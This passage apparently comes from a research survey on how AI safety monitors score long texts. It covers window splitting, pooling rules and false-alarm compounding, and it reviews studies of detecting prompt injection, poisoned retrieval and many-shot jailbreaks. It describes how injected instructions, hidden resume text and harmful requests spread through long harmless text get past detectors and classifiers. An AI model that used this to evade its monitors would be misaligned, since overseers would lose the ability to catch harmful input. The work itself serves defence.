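| Planted passkey, over 4,000 tokens | 30.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Planted fact ("needle"), over 4,000 tokens | 23.3 | 74.0 | 44.7 |
| Questions about stories (NarrativeQA) | 43.6 | 65.0 | 26.7 |
| Queries about meetings (QMSum) | 43.9 | 50.5 | 25.4 |
| Questions using Wikipedia (WikiMQA) | 79.4 | 86.0 | 43.5 |

The needle result doesn't fit the distinction between concentrated and spread-out evidence, although the passkey result and the collapse on real questions seem to fit it clearly. Like a passkey, a needle is a short planted passage, yet maximum pooling did much worse than mean pooling at finding it.

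The likely reason is that this maximum takes the highest value of each number in the vectors separately, rather than the highest score, so the combined vector can mix numbers from many unrelated chunks and resemble none of them. The mean also works differently on vectors than on scores. If two chunks each have a similarity of 0.5 to the query and are otherwise unrelated, their average has a similarity of 0.63, because the unrelated parts partly cancel out. Averaging two monitor scores of 0.5 gives 0.5. The retrieval results are therefore weak evidence about how a monitor should pool its scores.

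A more useful measure may be Lyu and colleagues' evidence concentration. For positive scores, it is (m − a)/m, where m is the highest chunk score and a is the average. It is 0.91 for the report with the planted instruction and 0 for a document whose windows all score the same. In the retrieval tests, the whole-document vector scored further below the best chunk as concentration increased. Some of that trend follows from the formulas, because both measures use the gap between m and a. But with unsplit documents, the typical score went from above the best chunk's to below it, which the formulas alone can't explain.

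### Running two rules together

A developer could calculate the same concentration for a monitor's scores on known harmful documents before choosing a rule. High values would favour a maximum or a short rolling mean, and low values would favour an average over the whole text. The calculation should include harmless documents from the same field, since the scores for a chemistry paper with a few alarming terms can be as concentrated as those for a real attack.

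If the harmful documents vary, the monitor can use both rules and flag a text when either one crosses its threshold. Giving each rule an FPR of 0.5% keeps the total at or below 1%. In the two cases at the start of this section, the mean's threshold would rise from 2.33 to 2.58 standard errors, and the maximum's would rise from 5.6s to 5.7s in the longer text. With independent scores, the pair would catch more than 99% of the harmful texts in both cases, whereas each rule alone would miss at least 93% of them in one of the two cases. Both rules can use the same token scores, so adding the second takes almost no extra computation. Neither rule can detect harm that doesn't affect the scores, which can happen when no single window contains the evidence.

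## What is lost when the meaning lies across several windows?

Splitting a text can destroy evidence that no pooling rule can restore. A window's edge may cut a harmful passage in two. A sentence may be harmful only because of something written outside its window. Or the evidence may be a set of facts too far apart to fit in any one window. Overlapping windows repair cut passages, but they help much less when the missing text is pages away.

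### Passages that cross a window's edge

Suppose a harmful passage of L tokens starts at a random point in a long document, and the windows are W tokens long and lie end to end. The passage can start at any of W positions within a window. It fits if it starts at one of the first W − L + 1 positions, and the window's edge cuts it if it starts at one of the other L − 1. The chance of a cut is therefore

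(L − 1) / W.

For a 100-token passage and 512-token windows, this is 99/512, or 19%.

Overlap can prevent these cuts. If the windows start S tokens apart, every passage starts within the first S positions of some window. All of those positions leave room for the whole passage as long as

S ≤ W − L + 1.

A 100-token passage needs a stride of at most 413 tokens, or an overlap of at least 99. Computation grows by a factor of about W/S, here 1.24. The 10,000-token report from the earlier example would need 24 windows instead of 20.

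The next table repeats the calculation for other passage lengths. Protection takes little extra computation for short passages but a great deal as the passage approaches the size of the window.

| Passage length (tokens) | Chance of a cut without overlap | Longest safe stride | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 493 | 1.04 times |
| 100 | 19% | 413 | 1.24 times |
| 256 | 50% | 257 | 2.0 times |
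| 400 | 78% | 113 | 4.5 times |
| 500 | 97% | 13 | 39 times |

The same rule appears in software that searches for exact strings. *GLoP* (2017) describes a tool that uses graphics processors to scan security logs, giving each processing thread a piece of the text. Neither thread finds a string that is split across two pieces, so the pieces must overlap by at least the length of the longest string minus one. The tool's developer knows that length from the list of strings, but a monitor's developer doesn't know how long the next harmful passage will be and has to choose a maximum length for the overlap to cover.

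The longest passage that is sure to fit in some window is W − S + 1, where W is the window length and S is the stride. This limit varies widely among existing monitors. It is 257 tokens for Sheltron, 65 tokens for Wolf Defender and 11 words for DeFuse. Wolf Defender's windows are 2,048 tokens long, however, so they would cut a 100-token passage only about 2% of the time. Heimann and colleagues used end-to-end windows for most detectors in their contract study, and these can split any passage longer than one token.

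A detector can still catch a passage that is cut in two, because one of the two windows contains at least half of it. With 512-token windows, only about 10% of random placements leave every window with fewer than 75 tokens of a 100-token passage. A detector that can recognise the passage from three-quarters of it would therefore miss about half as many passages as the 19% figure suggests. DeFuse has to recognise any injection of more than 15 words from a fragment, because the whole injection never fits in one of its windows.

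The report's four extra windows would also raise its chance of a false alarm from 18% to 21%, according to the compounding formula with a 1% error rate per window.

### Does overlap help in practice?

There is little direct evidence of what is lost. *Named Entity Recognition using Sliding Window Approach* (2026) tests windows for finding the names of people, places and organisations in long Marathi texts, where a window's edge can split a name of several words. The paper used four window sizes from 20 to 80 tokens, all with 25% overlap, and got F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, between 0.879 and 0.890. Because the overlap was always the same, these scores don't show how much it helped.

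The paper's merging method may also waste some of the benefit of overlapping windows. Where two windows cover the same word, it keeps the label from the later window, even if that window starts in the middle of a name and is missing the beginning. Max pooling avoids this problem because its result doesn't depend on the order of the windows.

*C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a test of detectors for AI-written Chinese text, varied the overlap of 512-token windows from 0% to 95% and averaged the window scores. The best average AUC came at 50% overlap for three detectors that need no training on labelled examples, and at about 20% for three trained ones. Neighbouring overlap settings gave nearly the same results. AI-written text usually has telltale features throughout, so losing a few words at a window's edge makes little difference. Detection of a short planted instruction could depend much more on the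 overlap.

Developers can also move the window boundaries instead of adding overlap. *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025) notes that methods that split by meaning suit texts with abrupt changes of topic better than fixed windows do. Splitting at the ends of sentences keeps each sentence whole, but it can still divide a passage of several sentences between two windows.

### Sentences that change meaning with their context

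Even a sentence that fits in one window may be impossible to judge from that window alone. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, gives the example "Delete all previous output". This is a normal instruction in a disk utility's manual but suspicious in a news article that an assistant has retrieved to answer a question.

If a window contains a sentence but not the text that shows whether it is harmful, the window is identical in the harmful and harmless cases. Both cases get the same score, so at any threshold the monitor either flags the harmless one or misses the harmful one.

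Rai tested detectors on 120 pairs of retrieved texts. Each pair contains the same sentence, once where it belongs and once as an injected instruction. A detector gets credit for a pair only if it labels both texts correctly. Rai's own detector, a language model with about half a billion parameters, reads the user's request along with the retrieved text, as does the untuned version of the model. The other detectors in the table read only the retrieved text.

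| Detector | Texts labelled correctly | Pairs fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rai's model | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| ProtectAI's injection classifier | 76.7% | 54.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) | 48.8% | 26.7% |
| Keyword filter | 58.8% | 17.5% |
| Rai's model before tuning | 52.9% | 11.7% |
| Prompt Guard | 54.2% | 9.2% |

Prompt Guard did worst on the pairs because it flagged most instructions of any kind. On the main test set, it caught 90.0% of the attacks but also flagged 69.0% of the harmless texts.

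Rai's term "context-blind" is misleading for detectors that don't read the user's request, because they can still use the text around the shared sentence. A classifier that read only that sentence would give both texts in a pair the same label and get none of the pairs fully right. ProtectAI's classifier got 65 of the 120 pairs right, so the surrounding text must often have been enough. A window long enough to include that text would have the same advantage.

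It is also unclear how much of the 21-point gap between the best two detectors comes from reading the request. Rai trained the winning model on texts from the same generator that produced the test. When Rai removed the request from the model's input on the main test set, recall fell only from 99.4% to 98.7%, and the false positive rate rose from 2.6% to 3.8%. Rai doesn't report this comparison separately for the 120 pairs.

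Some of the labels are debatable too. Rai had a second language model, with 120 billion parameters, check all the generated texts, given both the request and the retrieved text. It disagreed with at least one of the two labels in roughly half of the pairs. The winning model's 75.0% may therefore partly measure how well it learned the generator's criteria for an attack. The test shows that these sentences are hard for common detectors to classify, but it is weaker evidence about how much context helps detection.

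### Giving each window more context

Putting the user's request at the start of every window can supply missing context. If the request takes up 100 of the 512 tokens, the 10,000-token report needs 25 windows instead of 20. This works only if the request settles the question, which it doesn't when the deciding text is a heading three pages earlier that introduces a list of commands readers should never type.

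Designers of monitors for AI agents face the same choice about what to include. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) compares guards that read only an agent's proposed action with a language model that also reads a full description of the situation. One of the action-only guards has a policy of preferring the least disruptive option, but it can't apply that policy properly because its input doesn't include the other options.

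But more context can also make a monitor worse. When Rai paired each retrieved text with the request from an unrelated text, the tuned model's false positive rate rose to 8.5%, higher than with no request. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests guards on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that a harmful prompt makes guards more likely to flag the response, whether or not the response is harmful. Rai cites *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) as finding that adding even harmless retrieved documents changed Llama Guard's verdicts in roughly 8% to 11% of cases.

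### Evidence that no window contains

Suppose a company's file on a supplier gives the supplier's bank account number on page 2, and an invoice on page 30 lists an account number for payment. The file is harmless if the two numbers match, but the invoice is fraudulent if they differ. Both pages look ordinary, and they are too far apart to share a window.

A monitor that scores windows separately reaches its verdict in two steps, which one can write as

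verdict = g(f(w₁), f(w₂), …, f(w_K)).

The monitor scores each window with a classifier, then applies a pooling rule and a threshold to the scores to reach a verdict. If a fraudulent file and a harmless one have the same window scores, they get the same verdict, so the monitor is wrong about one of them. This is true whether the pooling rule is the maximum, the mean, higher criticism or any rule trained on the scores.

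Files like this must exist if there are more possible account numbers than possible scores. A score between 0 and 1 with three decimal places has 1,001 possible values, while an eight-digit account number has 100 million, so at least two account numbers, X and Y, must give the invoice page the same score. A harmless file with X on both pages then gets the same window scores as a fraudulent file with X on page 2 and Y on page 30. In practice, nearly every account number would give the page about the same score, because f measures how suspicious a page looks and account numbers look much alike.

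The maximum and the mean fail here even if every account number produces a different score. Call the scores of page 2 a_X and a_Y, depending on which account it names, and the scores of page 30 b_X and b_Y. All the other pages are the same in every file. The four possible files are:

| Account on page 2 | Account on page 30 | File | Sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | harmless | a_X + b_X |
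| Y | Y | harmless | a_Y + b_Y |
| X | Y | fraudulent | a_X + b_Y |
| Y | X | fraudulent | a_Y + b_X |

The two harmless sums add up to the same total as the two fraudulent ones, so no threshold on the mean can put both fraudulent files above it and both harmless files below it. The same argument rules out noisy-OR and log-sum-exp, since each increases with a sum that has one term per window. The maximum also fails. The highest of the four page scores appears in one harmless file and one fraudulent file, so those two files get the same maximum, or all four do if another page scores higher.

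An average can still catch evidence spread across several windows if each part makes its own window look slightly suspicious, as with slow manipulation over a long conversation. The proof also doesn't cover activation probes on a model that has processed the whole text, since their token scores aren't computed separately. But such a probe can catch spread-out evidence only if the model connected the relevant parts as it processed the text and the probe can detect that connection.

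A developer could try to bring distant pages together by scoring every pair of windows as one input. The 20 windows of the 10,000-token report form 190 pairs, so the monitor would process 19 times as many tokens. The attention tables would have nearly twice as many entries in total as a single table for the whole report. Scoring pairs would still not bring together evidence spread across three windows, and covering every set of three would take 1,140 inputs.

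### Passing on more than a score

The monitor can instead pass on information from each window for a later step to combine. In the supplier example, passing on any account numbers would be enough. But the developer has to know in advance what information will matter.

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies systems of this kind, in which one language model reads each piece of a text and writes a partial answer, and another combines the partial answers. One example is finding the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose one piece contains 3, 5 and 9 and the other contains 4, 7 and 8. If each model returns the second-smallest number in its own piece, the results are 5 and 7, and the right answer, 4, is missing from both results. To avoid this, each model has to return the two smallest numbers in its piece.

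Xu and colleagues split the performance of such a system into three factors:

overall fidelity = task fidelity × aggregator fidelity × model fidelity.

Each factor is a ratio of scores, and a value of 1 means nothing is lost. Task fidelity is the share of the ideal score that the best possible aggregator could reach from perfect partial answers. Aggregator fidelity measures how close the actual aggregator comes to that, and model fidelity reflects the loss from mistakes in the partial answers. In a monitor, the window scores are the partial answers and the pooling rule is the aggregator. If task fidelity is 0.5, even the best pooling rule can't raise the overall figure above 0.5. Xu and colleagues call this the "silo effect".

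Tests of the idea used texts of 128,000 tokens, split into pieces. In one task, the model looks up a value in a list of random pairs, which needs only one piece. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was right 99% of the time with 1,000-token pieces. A second task hides the name of one character in a script and asks who it is, which may require clues from many scenes. Llama's accuracy was 4% with 1,000-token pieces and 17% with 64,000-token pieces.

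Overlapping neighbouring pieces by 1,000 tokens didn't help; an overlap can only reconnect text close to a boundary. Llama's accuracy at naming the character stayed at 5% with 4,000-token pieces and at 7% with 16,000-token pieces. On open questions about long texts, its F1 score with the larger pieces fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

The character task measures more than the information lost by splitting, though. Llama was right only 18% of the time when it read the whole script, so most of its errors had causes other than splitting. GPT-4o mini, another 2024 model, scored 12% with 1,000-token pieces, three times Llama's score, and 19% with the whole script. If missing information were the only reason scores fell with splitting, the two models should have lost about the same amount. Some of Llama's loss must come from poor partial answers or poor merging, which better models could reduce.

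### Questions that need two facts

Ordinary question answering gives a clearer comparison. HotpotQA is a collection of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. For example, a reader may need one article to identify a film's director and another to find the director's birthplace.

In *ChunkRank* (Nautiyal, Bhatt and Nautiyal, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 answered such questions in two ways. In one, it read the whole document, about 1,300 tokens on average. In the other, it answered the question separately for each 256-token piece, and the system kept the first answer that wasn't blank. Of 136 questions, the model got 75 exactly right (55.1%) with the whole document and 47 (34.6%) with the pieces.

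Splitting made no significant difference on two sets of single-fact questions. Scores with and without splitting were 36.0% and 35.0% on Natural Questions, and 59.0% and 57.0% on TriviaQA. However, the pieces in these tests were up to 6,000 tokens long, so piece size changed along with question type. Pieces of 256 tokens might have hurt answers to simple questions too.

On a larger set of 400 HotpotQA questions, the model found no answer in any piece for 18%, compared with 2% for Natural Questions and 7% for TriviaQA. These blank answers are the closest parallel to a monitor that finds nothing suspicious in any window. Keeping a single piece's answer also resembles max pooling. Nautiyal and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't combine evidence from different pieces, so a system that merged partial answers might have recovered some of the loss.

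### Judging a reply together with its prompt

The same difficulty affects the safeguards that companies use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) reports that harmful requests spread through longer, harmless-looking text could get past the classifier Anthropic used to screen prompts. The paper doesn't attribute this to splitting the text into windows, so the result shows that distributed evidence is hard to detect even without splitting.

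Anthropic's earlier system used two separate classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's reply. The reply classifier didn't have access to the prompt, so it could miss a reply whose meaning was clear only from the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the reply in small batches as the model writes it, each time with the whole conversation as context. This can also help with distributed requests, whose parts are scattered through the prompt, because the reply often combines those parts.

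To compare the systems, Anthropic paid people to look for jailbreaks that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They set both systems to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations.

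| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 |
| Exchange classifiers in a cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 |

The exchange classifier halved the rate of vulnerabilities but needed about 50% more computation than the separate classifiers. The testers found four jailbreaks that got past the separate classifiers on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each, and one that did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

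These counts are too small for us to be sure of the improvement. If the two systems had been equally easy to break and each discovery was independent, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. Including the cascade reduces that probability to about 8%. But the questions and the payments had changed by the time Anthropic tested the cascade, so the results aren't fully comparable.

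The two systems also differed in ways other than context. The exchange classifier used a larger model than the old reply classifier, which is why it needed more computation. A larger model might have caught more jailbreaks even without the prompt. The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first test and Claude Opus 4 in the second, although Cunningham and colleagues don't think this mattered much. A fairer test would give the same classifier the replies with and without their prompts.

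The cascade avoided the extra computation, using less than a fifth as much as the single exchange classifier. Part of that reduction came from newer models and more efficient software. In the final version, an activation probe does the first screening, and Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1%.

An exchange classifier still has a maximum input length, so in a very long conversation a reply may again be separated from the text that explains it.

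## What do studies of injected documents, poisoned retrieval and long-context jailbreaks show?

Most studies of monitors on long texts run a detector and count its errors. This can show that the detector fails on long texts, but not that splitting or pooling is the cause. Three studies test splitting directly by changing how the same detector reads a text: Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*; Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*; and Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*. Splitting helped in the last two, but in LongPIBench it mainly reduced missed attacks while increasing false alarms.

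### Instructions planted in long documents

LongPIBench covers four tasks: reviewing a research paper, screening a resume, reviewing a code change and summarising an email thread. In each, the attacker wants a particular result, such as a high rating for the paper. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 write 100 documents for each task. They repeated the tests on real papers rejected by a machine learning conference, resumes from a job site, code changes from GitHub and Enron emails. The documents range from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. In the detector tests, the injected text is written as if it came from someone in authority.

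The table shows the lowest and highest error rates of nine detectors across the four tasks.

| Detector | FPR, synthetic | FNR, synthetic | FPR, real | FNR, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT classifier | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0–3% |
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% | 63–100% | 0–7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% | 46–100% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% | 17–53% | 0–50% |
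| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% | 0–2% | 33–100% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% | 0% | 18–74% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Embedding-based detector | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Four detectors flagged many harmless documents, and two flagged nothing. With 100 documents per task, each rate could be off by up to about 10 percentage points, which is small compared with these differences. PIShield raised no false alarms and caught 87% of the injections in synthetic code reviews, but only 15% of those in synthetic emails.

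The false alarms probably have more than one cause. Known-answer detection gives a language model a test instruction followed by the document, and treats the document as contaminated if the model doesn't follow the instruction. DataSentinel uses the same method with a fine-tuned model. A long harmless document may distract the model from the test instruction just as an injection would, causing false alarms even when the document isn't split.

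For Prompt Guard 2, compounding is a more likely cause. Its documentation recommends splitting text into 512-token segments and using the highest segment score. If a paper had 20 segments, a false positive rate of 6.7% per segment would be enough to produce the 75% rate observed on synthetic papers. The documentation for the original Prompt Guard recommends the same procedure, but that detector flagged only 4% of the same papers and missed 62% of the injections. The classifier and its threshold therefore matter as much as the pooling rule.

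Truncation could explain the DeBERTa classifier's results. Liu and colleagues don't say how they handled documents that exceeded a detector's input limit. In a separate re-evaluation, Liu truncated inputs at 512 tokens for ProtectAI's classifiers, the family that includes this one. The main LongPIBench tests probably placed the injection near the end, because their attack success rates on all four tasks match those for that position. A classifier that read only the harmless opening would miss every injection and raise no false alarms, but so could one that read everything and didn't recognise this kind of injection.

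### Changing the size of the segments

Liu and colleagues also split the documents into segments of various sizes and flagged a document if the detector flagged any segment. Smaller segments reduced the false negative rate but raised the false positive rate for most detectors, and no segment size gave a good balance between the two.

Dilution and compounding would produce this pattern, but so would lowering the detector's threshold, which also reduces misses and increases false alarms. The benchmark reports only FPR and FNR, so we can't tell whether smaller segments make injected documents easier to distinguish from harmless ones or just make the detector flag more of both. DeFuse, for example, flagged every long email at its default threshold, even though it ranked them almost perfectly.

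Another experiment kept the attack the same but varied how much of a paper the model read. It tested defences that try to stop a model from obeying an injection, not detectors. One was MetaSecAlign 8B, a model trained to ignore instructions in documents. The attack succeeded against it 0% of the time with only the abstract, 2% with two more sections, and 78% with the full paper. Without a defence, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at every length.

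The 78% is probably an average over all four tasks, because every number in the full-paper row equals that average. In the benchmark's main results, the figure for MetaSecAlign on paper review alone is 100%, so the true increase may be steeper. Liu and colleagues caution that they can't separate the effects of dilution and position, because adding text makes the injection a smaller part of the input but can also change where it sits relative to the user's instruction.

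### The same detectors on other texts

In *PISanitizer*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran three of the same detectors on six collections of long texts, with the injection at a random position. DataSentinel and Attention Tracker flagged every text, harmful or not. Prompt Guard raised no false alarms but missed 50% to 99% of the injections.

*PIArena* (2026) includes both short and long texts. It doesn't report detector error rates, but its results allow rough estimates. When a detector flags a text, the system refuses to answer, so false alarms lower the average answer quality when there is no attack. The table shows how much of that quality remains with DataSentinel. For two other detectors, it shows the success rate of a standard attack as a fraction of its success rate with no defence, which roughly equals the miss rate.

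| Texts | Quality kept, DataSentinel | Attacks remaining, Prompt Guard | Attacks remaining, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, short passages | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| HotpotQA, retrieved passages | 99% | 16% | 26% |
| HotpotQA, long version | 24% | 85% | 76% |
| GovReport | 25% | 93% | 81% |
| Passage retrieval, long | 8% | 100% | 73% |

All three detectors do well on short passages and badly on long texts. For Prompt Guard, these estimates are within 7 percentage points of the miss rates that Geng and colleagues measured on all six long collections. This agreement isn't fully independent, because the two studies and LongPIBench come from overlapping research groups.

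Other results conflict. DataSentinel flagged all the harmless news collections in the earlier study, but in *PIArena* it reduced answer quality on news by only about a sixth. Attention Tracker flagged every text in the earlier study, but at most 53% of the harmless documents in any LongPIBench task. The false positive rates in these studies may therefore depend heavily on how the researchers set up the detectors.

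Injections can also evade detection in short texts. When an attacker could reword the injection after seeing how the defence responded, every attack on SQuAD's short passages got past Prompt Guard.

The web-page detector in *BrowseSafe++* shows that splitting a page and taking the maximum score can work. Its developers trained it on sections of web pages centred on the injection, paired with matching sections of harmless pages, and set the threshold before the test. The FPR was 0.83% on HTML, 0.88% on Markdown and 1.24% on the accessibility tree, a simplified version of the page used by software such as screen readers. The F1 scores were 98.2, 90.6 and 90.4 respectively. These figures imply recall of about 97% on HTML and 83.5% on the other two, if half of the test pages contained an injection.

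The training and test pages came from the same benchmark, which gives this detector an advantage over the general-purpose ones in LongPIBench. The test also didn't include a version without windows, so it can't show how much the windows contributed. It does show that a max-pooled detector can have a low document-level FPR when its developers train it on pieces of text like those it will score and choose the threshold for whole pages.

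### Hidden text that gives no instructions

Real attacks may not resemble the injections in these benchmarks. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 resumes from the recruitment company hireEZ. About 1% contained text that a person couldn't see but software could extract. In more than 90% of these cases, the hidden text contained no instructions. Applicants had usually hidden extra skills or experience to influence the matching software.

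The researchers ran existing detectors on 10,000 of the resumes, of which 100 contained hidden text. Prompt Guard caught 5 of the 100, and PromptArmor, which asks a language model to look for injections, caught 7. DataSentinel caught 87, but only 0.9% of the resumes it flagged were malicious, which is worse than the 1% expected from choosing at random. That means it flagged about 97% of the harmless resumes.

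Most of Prompt Guard's and PromptArmor's misses can be explained without resume length, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that long resumes overwhelm the injected text. Both detectors were designed to find instructions, and if only about 10 of the 100 malicious resumes contained any, they may have caught most of those. Smaller windows wouldn't help with the rest, because a hidden list of skills reads like a visible one.

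The researchers' own detector instead looks for signs of hidden text, such as tiny fonts and text that matches the background, and sends only the suspicious excerpts to a language model. The researchers estimate that 86.1% of the resumes it flags are malicious. It costs about $0.0001 per resume. This detector also examines small pieces of a document separately, but it uses information that plain text doesn't contain. Its recall is less certain, because the researchers checked only 100 of the 61,151 resumes that both of their detectors had passed. They found no hidden text in those 100.

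### Poisoned retrieval

Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and adds the best-matching passages to the user's question before a language model answers. Someone who can add documents to the collection may be able to change the answers. The 2025 paper PoisonedRAG studied attacks that do this by planting false information.

Geng and colleagues' defence finds and removes text that makes a model follow instructions, so it can't detect false information, such as a sentence that simply names a malicious software package as the best one for a job. The researchers note that such attacks can be extremely hard to stop without extra information.

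Some poisoned passages look unusual, often because the attacker has added words to make the search system select them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, use this to check each document separately. Their filter hides important words and measures the probability a language model assigns to each one in its position. Inserted words tend to have very low probabilities. The filter removed over 90% of the poisoned content while keeping relevant documents, but it may miss a false statement in natural prose because the wording may not be unusual.

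Other filters use information from outside the passage. The filter in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) has a small language model draft an answer from the question and a single passage, then compares the passage with the question and draft together. This can reveal how the passage would influence the answer, but the filter still checks only one passage at a time.

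The system in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) retrieves more passages than usual, then combines a test for unusual wording with a measure of text similarity. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of RAG attacks and defences, describes filters that check for passages inconsistent with the other evidence, and filters based on how trustworthy the source is. A consistency filter can detect that one passage contradicts four others, which scoring each passage separately can't do. But if the attacker controls most of the retrieved passages, the legitimate ones may look inconsistent.

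*RAGuard* (2026) instead measures each retrieved document's influence by generating an answer without it and checking how much the answer changes. It then removes documents with an abnormal influence. Ten documents require ten extra answers before the final one. The method could miss two poisoned documents that make the same false statement, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

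False alarms matter less here than in ordinary document screening. If a search returns ten passages and the filter has a 1% FPR on each, it would wrongly remove at least one passage from about 10% of harmless searches, assuming independent errors, but the model would usually still have the other nine. These retrieval studies test filters on retrieved texts and don't compare ways of splitting a long document, so they provide only indirect evidence about chunking.

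Retrieved passages can also change a monitor's verdict on the user's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* tested five models as monitors on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages. The added text changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. A single passage caused most of the effect, and using ten made little further difference for most models.

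If dilution were the only cause, the decline would be steadier as more passages were added. The first passage may matter most because it turns a plain question into an unfamiliar kind of input. In this case, checking the question separately from the retrieved passages avoids the problem, but it misses harm that depends on both.

### Many-shot jailbreaks

A many-shot jailbreak puts many examples of an assistant answering harmful questions into one prompt. Language models learn patterns from their prompts, so a model may then answer another harmful question. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) credits the discovery to Anil and colleagues, who reported the weakness in 2024 in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta.

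Many-shot jailbreak prompts can be well short of a model's maximum length. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) studies a defence that adds one safe example to the prompt. The prompts in that study averaged 1,647 to 5,330 tokens, depending on the model, or 4 to 11 windows of 512 tokens.

A many-shot prompt repeats harmful exchanges throughout the context, so nearly every window may contain one, and a max-pooled monitor has to flag only one window to catch the prompt. If the monitor flags 10% of harmful windows and its errors are independent, it would catch 96% of prompts with 30 such windows. A 1% error rate on harmless windows would also produce false alarms on 26% of harmless prompts of that length. If every example looked harmless by itself and only the overall pattern was dangerous, each window would get a low score and the monitor would miss the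 attack.

### Testing chunks directly

Chen and colleagues first measured how safety models perform when they read a long text in one pass. They tested 13 models, two of them in both strict and loose settings. Each test text contained a short harmful or harmless passage surrounded by Wikipedia text. As the total length grew from 250 to 32,000 words, average recall fell from 76% to 25%.

A control experiment replaced the Wikipedia text with copies of the harmful passage. Recall fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the original loss came from the harmless text rather than length alone. But the control may understate the effect of length, because every extra copy gives the model another chance to detect the harm.

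The researchers then split the texts into separate chunks of 64 to 512 words and flagged a text if the model flagged any chunk or the whole text. The system chose the chunk size based on the text's length and could leave a text unsplit. The table shows the average results for six models.

| Test | One pass | With chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Many-shot jailbreaks, recall | 73.6% | 100.0% |
| Harmful requests in long harmless text, recall | 65.0% | 81.3% |
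| Passages planted in Wikipedia text, F1 | 64.9 | 82.0 |

This is the clearest evidence that splitting can help, but the first two tests contain only attacks, so a monitor that flagged everything would also get 100%. Each many-shot prompt also ends with a question that is harmful by itself, so the model may have needed only the chunk containing that question.

One model also accounts for much of the improvement on many-shot prompts. Splitting raised YuFeng-XGuard's recall from 10.6% to 100%, but its recall started low mostly because the examples in the prompt disrupted the format of its answers, making 88.1% of the answers unreadable. Excluding this model, average recall before splitting was 86.2%.

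That failure suggests a reason to split long prompts besides avoiding dilution. Average recall on many-shot prompts fell from 93.3% to 39.4% as the prompts became 16 times longer, even though the added examples were harmful. The examples may influence the monitor as well as the model it protects, and smaller chunks limit how many examples the monitor reads at once.

The tests provide much less evidence about false alarms. Chen and colleagues removed every Wikipedia passage that any of several safety models had flagged, which also removed much of the text most likely to cause false alarms. A 32,000-word document has 63 chunks of 512 words or 500 chunks of 64 words. At a 1% false-positive rate per chunk, the compounding formula gives a document FPR of 47% with the larger chunks and 99% with the smaller ones.

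Some indirect evidence suggests that splitting adds false alarms. On one set of long model outputs, splitting lowered PolyGuard's F1 score from 78.1 to 75.9. The system kept every alarm from the first pass, so splitting couldn't have reduced recall and must have added false alarms. LongPIBench's harmless documents hadn't been through a similar filter, which may be one reason splitting looked worse there.

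Splitting still improved average F1 with other kinds of surrounding text, from 47.0 to 71.0 with conversations, from 67.9 to 80.0 with code, and from 57.4 to 74.1 with Chinese Wikipedia. These gains are large, but an operator would also need to know the false positive rate on ordinary long documents.

*Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) reports an even larger gain in recall with few additional false alarms. Its system decodes disguised text, splits the input, has a language model check each chunk, and combines the evidence. Compared with GPT-5.2 alone, the system using GPT-5.2 raised recall from 59.6% to 98.0% and the FPR from 1.7% to 2.0%. Several steps changed at once, so the result can't show how much splitting contributed. The paper also reports 100% precision for GPT-5.2 alone, which would mean no false alarms and so contradicts the 1.7% FPR.

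A monitor can split a conversation by turn instead of by token. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes a scanner that scores windows of several user messages and takes the highest score. A window of one message misses the context that an attacker builds over several turns, while a window covering the whole history mixes the harmful turn with harmless ones. The scanner ignores the assistant's replies, so it can also miss harm that depends on them.

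### Long prompts that are harmful throughout

Ronchetti tested prompts that were already long, instead of hiding harmful passages in harmless text. The monitor, kNNGuard, compares a language model's activations at the end of a prompt with those from 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples. On prompts about harmful subjects, its average AUC across two models fell from 0.742 for prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 for those of more than 1,000.

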